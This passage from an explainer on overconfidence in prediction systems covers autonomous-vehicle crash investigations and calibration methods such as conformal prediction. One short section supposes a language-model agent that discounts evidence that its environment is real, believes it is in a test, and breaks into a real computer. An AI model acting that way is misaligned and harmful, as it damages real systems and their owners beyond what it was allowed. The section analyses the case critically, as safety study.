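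The NTSB found that the Tesla driver had misplaced confidence in the automation. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report includes a timeline of how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go.

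| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
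| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted each object's path based on its classification. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did for her.

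These errors turned an easy stop into an emergency. The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. We can use the recorded speeds to estimate how hard it would have had to brake to stop in time, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 | 48 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

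Uber's system treated any stop that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² as an emergency. By the time it predicted a collision, the car would have had to brake harder than that to stop in time.

The system's forecasts were overconfident in one sense. Its repeated changes of label suggested that the classification was uncertain, so a well-calibrated forecast would have covered a wide range of future positions, including the car's own lane. Until a second and a half before impact, every path in the timeline left her outside that lane, and the car continued at about 44 mph.

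But the reports attribute the wrong paths to design rules, not to a network's inflated probabilities. The system could not assign an object the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and adjusting the probabilities of the paths it did consider would not have added the missing one. Uber also had ample experience with the route. Its test vehicles had driven it about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing there.

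After the system recognised the danger, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the human operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The system then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

If the car had started braking at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which, according to Volvo's simulations, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before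 impact.

These choices were lopsided, though none was an error in a predicted probability. Uber's engineers had added a delay to check predictions of danger, but the NTSB describes no similar check on predictions that the road was clear. To improve the predictions after the crash, Uber kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also phased out the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

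### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, including a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

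As the pedestrian walked across its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. This prediction was correct, but one correct prediction does not show whether the model's confidence was justified. Koopman argues that the acceleration was inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must slow down for people in crosswalks.

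The pedestrian then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car stopped tracking her reliably. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would still have avoided her, but the car sent no braking command for another half a second. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. According to Koopman's timeline, that was true only until shortly after the Nissan hit her.

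The most harmful error came after the car had stopped. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose what to do after a collision based on features such as the impact's location and apparent severity. It mistook this frontal collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying still. The car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff had connected to it.

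The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Staying still would have done little harm. If dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is trapped is above 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier choice between braking and continuing. The car had just lost track of an injured pedestrian and hit something in front of it, so no sensible estimate of that probability could have been so low.

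The software may have calculated a probability that was far too small, which would be overconfidence, or it may have calculated no such probability and applied the response for side impacts. The recall report fits the second explanation better but doesn't rule out the first. Koopman's proposal to require approval from remote staff before the car moved would have helped in either case. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move, and the car's body partly hid the pedestrian from its lidar.

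Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars. It said that a car with the updated version would have stayed where it was.

### Recalls and fleet records

An earlier Cruise recall is more explicitly about prediction. According to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), software on 300 vehicles could "inaccurately predict the movement" of articulated vehicles such as buses and lorries with trailers. The notice does not mention uncertainty, so it is unclear whether the forecasts were centred in the wrong place, their stated range was too narrow, or both. A planner could allow for a badly centred forecast if the stated range were wide enough.

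NHTSA began investigating Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians before the November 2023 recall and closed the case in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. The car took avoiding action in all five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise to determine whether the company's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA closed the case because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating, without stating whether the cars had underestimated the risk to pedestrians before a collision.

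These conflicts could have provided a rough test of calibration, but NHTSA's summary does not include the software's estimates of collision risk. Five collisions in 1,113 conflicts is a rate of about 0.45%. If the software had estimated an average risk of 0.05%, we would expect about half a collision, so five would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If it had estimated 0.3%, we would expect about three, and five would not be surprising.

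Operators of driverless fleets also compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. These comparisons matter for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road, but they are weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles and human drivers have four, but half of the fleet's crashes happen at one type of junction, where its model puts the risk at a tenth of its true value. The fleet is safer overall, but its model is dangerously overconfident at those junctions. A fleet can also compensate for poor forecasts by driving slowly or braking quickly.

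### AI agents that mistake reality for a test

A language-model agent could make a similar mistake about its surroundings. Suppose testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agent finds evidence that the computers it can reach are real, discounts it, and breaks into one of them.

We could interpret this as overconfidence. An agent that is almost certain it is in a simulation will give almost no weight to the risk of harming real people, just as a planner ignores a collision to which its model assigns zero probability. If breaking into a real system is 1,000 times as bad as failing a test, even a 1% chance that the system is real should stop the agent.

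This is only one interpretation. The agent had good reason to start out confident that the situation was simulated, because the testers had told it so. It may have updated that belief too little, or it may have recognised a real possibility of harm and carried on anyway. Better calibration would help with the first problem but not the second. Asking the agent afterwards how sure it had been would not establish which happened, because its answer might not match whatever had guided its actions.

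### Missing probabilities

Investigators usually publish a system's decisions but seldom its confidence in them. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Uber crash explains that the system generated several possible paths for each object. The published timeline gives a classification and a predicted path at each moment, but no probabilities. The system may have generated a path across the road and assigned it a low probability, although the NTSB's description of the design makes this unlikely.

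For the Cruise collision, even the direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her is redacted. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. But the firm's task was to establish what Cruise had told officials, and it left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineering experts.

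Without the network's probabilities, we can rarely distinguish miscalibration from a missing sensor reading, a bad rule or a gap in the training data. Any of these can make a car continue towards a person as if the road were clear, and they need different remedies. Recalibration could raise a probability that is too low, but it could not make Tesla's radar respond to crossing traffic or restore the positions that Uber's software discarded.

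To test the model, investigators would need its forecasts from similar situations that ended safely, as well as the published probability from a single crash. Looking only at crashes can make even a calibrated model seem overconfident, as with the dashcam scenes.

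## Tests of methods that correct overconfidence

Developers usually correct overconfidence before deployment, using data they have already collected. The simplest methods adjust a network's probabilities to match the outcomes of held-out examples. Others average the predictions of several networks, add a margin to each forecast, or make the planner stop or request help when its uncertainty is high.

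### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer leaves the network unchanged and picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. In the earlier example of the car ahead, doubling the logits raised the probability of "keeps going" from 93.6% to 99.7% and lowered the probability of "swerves" from 1.7% to 0.03%. A temperature of 2 would reverse both changes. Changing the temperature doesn't affect accuracy because the order of the classes stays the same.

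Correcting a network's confidence with held-out data often works well on data like the training set. In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using 20,000 held-out photographs for the correction. Temperature scaling cut the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.79% to 1.66%. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured for similar confidences, cut it to 0.99%.

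A single temperature cannot fix probabilities that are wrong relative to one another. The earlier model gives 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% when the true figures are 90%, 5% and 5%. A temperature of about 2.6 would raise "swerves" from 0.1% to 5%, but it would also lower "keeps going" from the correct 90% to about two thirds.

A temperature fitted in one set of conditions can also be wrong in another. Suppose a temperature of 2 is right in clear weather, but in fog the network produces the same logits and is correct only 60% of the time. The right temperature for fog would be about 6.3, which would make the network badly underconfident on clear days. A developer without foggy examples has no way to discover that a temperature of 2 is wrong in fog.

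Lehmann and colleagues saw this failure in their satellite study. They fitted each network's temperature on 400 clear images and then added cloud. At the third level of cloud, the correction raised the average ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for the Earth-observation models and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the general models.

Similar corrections exist for predicted ranges. Malik and colleagues' planner applies the same adjustment to every forecast. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, instead train a small second network that takes the forecast as input and learns how outcomes are distributed after forecasts of that shape. In one example, the correction expands wide ranges but leaves narrow ones unchanged. Because the second network receives only the forecast, it applies the same correction on dry and icy roads if the first network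 makes the same narrow forecast for both.

### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed averaging the predictions of an ensemble whose networks start from different random weights. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the averaged forecast has the variance

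$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The second term measures disagreement.

In the earlier example, a car passes an obstacle with 1 metre to spare. Suppose five networks all predict a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, but predict average drifts of −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 metres. Averaging their forecasts gives a standard deviation of 0.41 metres and raises the probability of contact from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 800, so the planner brakes. If all five networks had predicted an average drift of zero, averaging would not have changed the forecast.

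Networks trained on the same data can make the same errors. Different starting weights lead to different solutions only where the data allow more than one, and even then the networks may extrapolate in the same way because they share an architecture and training method. If every pedestrian in the data gives way to cars, all five networks may predict that the next one will too. In the robot tests described earlier, ensembles reacted to noisy or missing sensor readings, but not to delayed camera images or a pedestrian who would not give way.

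In the satellite study, an ensemble of five final layers reduced ECE only partly under moderate cloud. For one model, Prithvi, it lowered ECE by 2.6 percentage points at the third level of cloud and raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth. This is a weak test of ensembles because all five layers received the same features from one frozen network, and training pulls linear layers towards the same solution. Ovadia and colleagues, who trained whole networks separately, found that ensembles were the most robust overall of the methods they tested, although the ensembles' calibration also got worse under shift.

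Bayesian methods average over many sets of weights that fit the data acceptably. Doing this for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so some developers do it only for the last layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that the last-layer method keeps a two-class network's confidence below a fixed limit far from the data, where an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%.

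Suppose the logit grows by 0.2 for each unit of distance from the data, and uncertainty about the weights gives that growth rate a standard deviation of 0.1. Far from the data, each plausible set of weights gives a confidence near 100%, but about 2.3% of them predict the other class, so the average confidence never exceeds 97.7%. If the other class is "collision", a 2.3% probability is ample reason to brake. Halving the uncertainty about the weights, however, would raise the limit to 99.997%. The probability of collision would then be about 1 in 30,000, below the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000 in the obstacle example. The theorem guarantees that a limit exists, but the limit may be too high to change the planner's choice.

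Lehmann and colleagues tested a related method that replaces a network's final layer with a Gaussian process, which keeps a distribution over functions that fit the data. The method roughly halved expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clear images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. It was also hard to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several networks.

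### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to each forecast and limits how often the outcome falls outside it. To get an error rate of 1%, a developer could do the following:

1. Run the trained network on 999 situations that it did not see in training.
2. Record each error, such as the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and real positions.
3. Sort the errors and take the 990th smallest as the margin.
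4. In use, treat the pedestrian as possibly being anywhere within that margin of the predicted position.

The error from a new situation brings the total to 1,000 errors. If the situations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the margin only if at least 990 of the recorded errors are smaller, so it must have one of the ten ranks from 991 to 1,000, which has a probability of 1%.

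Nothing in this argument depends on the network being good. A poor network simply gets a larger margin.

However, the 1% is an average over all situations. Suppose 990 of the 999 pedestrians stay on the pavement, with errors below half a metre, and the other nine step into the road, with errors of about 2 metres. The margin is then less than half a metre. The guarantee still holds with this margin, which covers everyone on the pavement but none of the pedestrians who step into the road.

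*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that keeps these margins around moving pedestrians. The method divides the permitted error rate among the time steps, so 5% over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%) stayed within the margins throughout. The target was 95%, so the margins were wider than necessary.

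They then ran a simulated car through a junction with four pedestrians 100 times. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance once, while the theorem allows an average of five violations. This is encouraging, but the planner departed from the theorem in several ways. It used the smallest margin found at any point in the drive, set the margins for 30 steps of a 60-step drive because calibration data were limited, and could relax the safety rule when no plan satisfied it.

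### When the planner changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how pedestrians move, but on a real road they often do. A planner that starts using margins drives differently from the one used to collect the calibration data, so people respond differently and the errors in that data no longer represent the new ones.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) compared three planners in simulations of vehicles that react to one another. One planner had no margins, one had margins calibrated once, and one repeatedly collected new data, retrained its predictor and recalibrated.

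| Vehicles | Margins | Outside margin | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two | Calibrated once | 0.3% (15% allowed) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Updated repeatedly | 4.1% (15% allowed) | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | Calibrated once | 40.4% (10% allowed) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three | Updated repeatedly | 7.1% (10% allowed) | 0% | 97% |

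Even the margins that were calibrated only once prevented most collisions. But with two vehicles they were far too wide, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using margins, outcomes fell outside the margins four times as often as allowed. A developer could not have predicted from the calibration data whether the margins would be too wide or too narrow.

Updating fixed both problems in these tests, but every round requires a safe place to collect data. Updating may also fail to converge. When Binny and Dixit recalibrated the three-vehicle planner without retraining the predictor, the margins seemed to converge but then began to change again.

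Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, offer a guarantee for each round. They measure the margin $q$ under the current plan and then enlarge it before changing the plan:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta \, \lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

The last factor is the size of the change in the plan, and $\beta$ limits how far such a change can shift other people's paths. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, margins calibrated without interaction almost never contained the pedestrian's path, against a target of 90%. The enlarged margins met the target. This pedestrian always moved away from the car, so a collision did not necessarily follow when the pedestrian left the predicted region.

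In a second test, with drones trained to avoid each other, no method led to a collision, because the other drones reacted little to changes in the plan. The guarantee holds only if $\beta$ is valid and the starting margin is safe. Both conditions are easy to meet in a simulation with known rules, but nobody knows a reliable $\beta$ for pedestrians in traffic.

### Adjusting decisions directly

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid the need for exchangeable data by adjusting the planner while it runs. A number $\lambda$ sets how boldly the planner acts. After each step, the algorithm measures a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and applies the rule

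$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A loss above the target makes the planner more cautious, and a loss below it makes the planner bolder.

Adding up the updates over $t$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\text{average loss} = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{t+1}}{\eta t}.$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as long as $\lambda$ has a lower bound. It has one if some setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within $K$ steps. The average loss is then at most $\varepsilon + \bigl((\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K\bigr)/t$, even if an adversary chooses how other people move.

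This guarantee is poorly suited to preventing disasters. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1, the target is 1%, $\lambda$ starts 1 unit above the safe setting, the learning rate is 0.1 and $K$ is 10. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 3%, which allows 30 steps with a collision. The rule also responds only to losses that have already occurred, so the loss must be one that rises before anyone gets hurt.

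Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of pedestrians. Their target was an average distance of at least 2 metres between the robot and the nearest person. They compared their method with one that adjusts the size of prediction regions as it runs.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
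|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Adjusts prediction regions | 25–27 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes |
| Adjusts decisions, learning rate 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Adjusts decisions, learning rate 100 or more | 16–17 s | 1.1–1.3 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Always very cautious | Never | 2.3 m | 6.3 m | No |

Adjusting decisions was faster because the robot ignored bad forecasts about people who were not in its way. With a learning rate of 50, however, the robot collided with someone even though its average distance was well above the target. The test covers only one scene, and the recorded people could not react to the robot. Some collisions happened because the prediction regions grew so large that the robot stopped and a recorded pedestrian walked into it.

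### Stopping and asking for help

A robot can also stop when a network signals danger. Park and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that moved through buildings using camera images. A network estimated the probability that the robot could no longer stop safely, and the robot stopped for good if this reached a threshold. They chose the threshold using the bound

$$P(\text{unsafe run}) \le P(\text{unsafe without the rule}) \times P(\text{network misses the danger}).$$

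They estimated each factor on the right from recorded runs, then raised each estimate to allow for chance. The resulting limit holds with 99% confidence, provided that new runs come from the same source.

Without the rule, about 70% of runs were unsafe. To meet a limit of 10%, the network could miss at most one danger in seven. The rule met the limit, whereas stopping at a predicted probability of 50% did not. Reducing unsafe runs from 70% to 10% requires stopping at least 60% of all runs. Most of the stops were due to how unsafe the robot was to begin with. Histogram binning without the allowance for chance performed about as well, so the main benefit of the method is the guarantee.

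Stopping when confidence is low works only if confidence falls when the network is wrong. In the satellite study, letting each network skip the tenth of images on which it was least confident improved accuracy on clear images, but this benefit disappeared as the distortion increased. On about 14% of distorted images, the Earth-observation models were wrong with more than 90% confidence, even though the distortion had changed their internal representation of the image by more than the typical amount. The same happened with the general models on 6% of distorted images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using these internal changes, instead of confidence, as the warning sign.

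*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) describes a method for robots that plan with language models to ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous. For example, a robot may be told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The language model assigns probabilities to several possible next steps, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help otherwise. The user sets the target success rate, and tasks completed with help count as successes.

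When a model is overconfident, the method makes the robot ask more questions. With 999 calibration tasks and an error rate of 1%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option. If the model is often sure of a wrong option, the cut-off might be as low as 0.5%. Many tasks will then have two or more options above the cut-off, and the robot will have to ask a person each time. Requiring a higher success rate also lowers the cut-off. *LBAP* (2024) tries to reduce the number of questions by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each step is feasible.

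A robot can also hand over to a cautious backup controller instead of a person. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot does this when its planned actions seem likely to spill a bottle. A conformal threshold limits the probability of accepting actions that would cause a spill, but again only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

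### Rare outcomes that are almost absent from the data

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps off the kerb without warning, and until then looks like all the others. The developer's data contain few or no such cases.

Temperature scaling can make overconfidence worse. If all of a collision classifier's held-out examples ended safely and it labelled them all correctly, lowering the temperature always reduces the log loss, so fitting the temperature pushes the predicted probability of a collision even closer to zero.

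An ensemble's average cannot exceed its highest member, so the average can reach the step's true probability of 1 in 1,000 only if at least one network predicts that figure or higher. This is unlikely if every network has learned from the same data that such pedestrians stay put. A Bayesian last layer has a similar weakness, because it lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs and this pedestrian looks familiar. Both methods are more useful when the situation is strange, such as when a new type of vehicle appears. Stopping or asking for help is also more useful in those situations, since nothing about this pedestrian would lower the network's confidence.

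Conformal prediction can bound the risk of an outcome that never appears in the data. If a developer uses the largest of 9,999 errors as the margin, the chance that the next error exceeds it is at most 1 in 10,000, whether or not anyone in the data stepped into the road. With fewer than 9,999 cases, the procedure returns an infinite margin for that error rate. Dividing the same limit among 20 time steps raises the requirement to 199,999 separate cases. The formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to allow for reactions would require about 150 million runs under each version of the plan. If a few people in the data did step out, the largest error will be about 2 metres, so the car must keep that distance from everyone and may be unable to move.

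A developer could instead calibrate on dangerous cases alone, for example by setting an alarm's threshold at the lowest danger score the network gives to any of 99 pedestrians who stepped into the road. The alarm would then miss at most 1% of similar cases on average. The developer could realistically collect 99 such cases from staged tests or accident videos like those used to train the world model described earlier. But if the network cannot distinguish these pedestrians from the others, the alarm will go off for almost everyone on the pavement.
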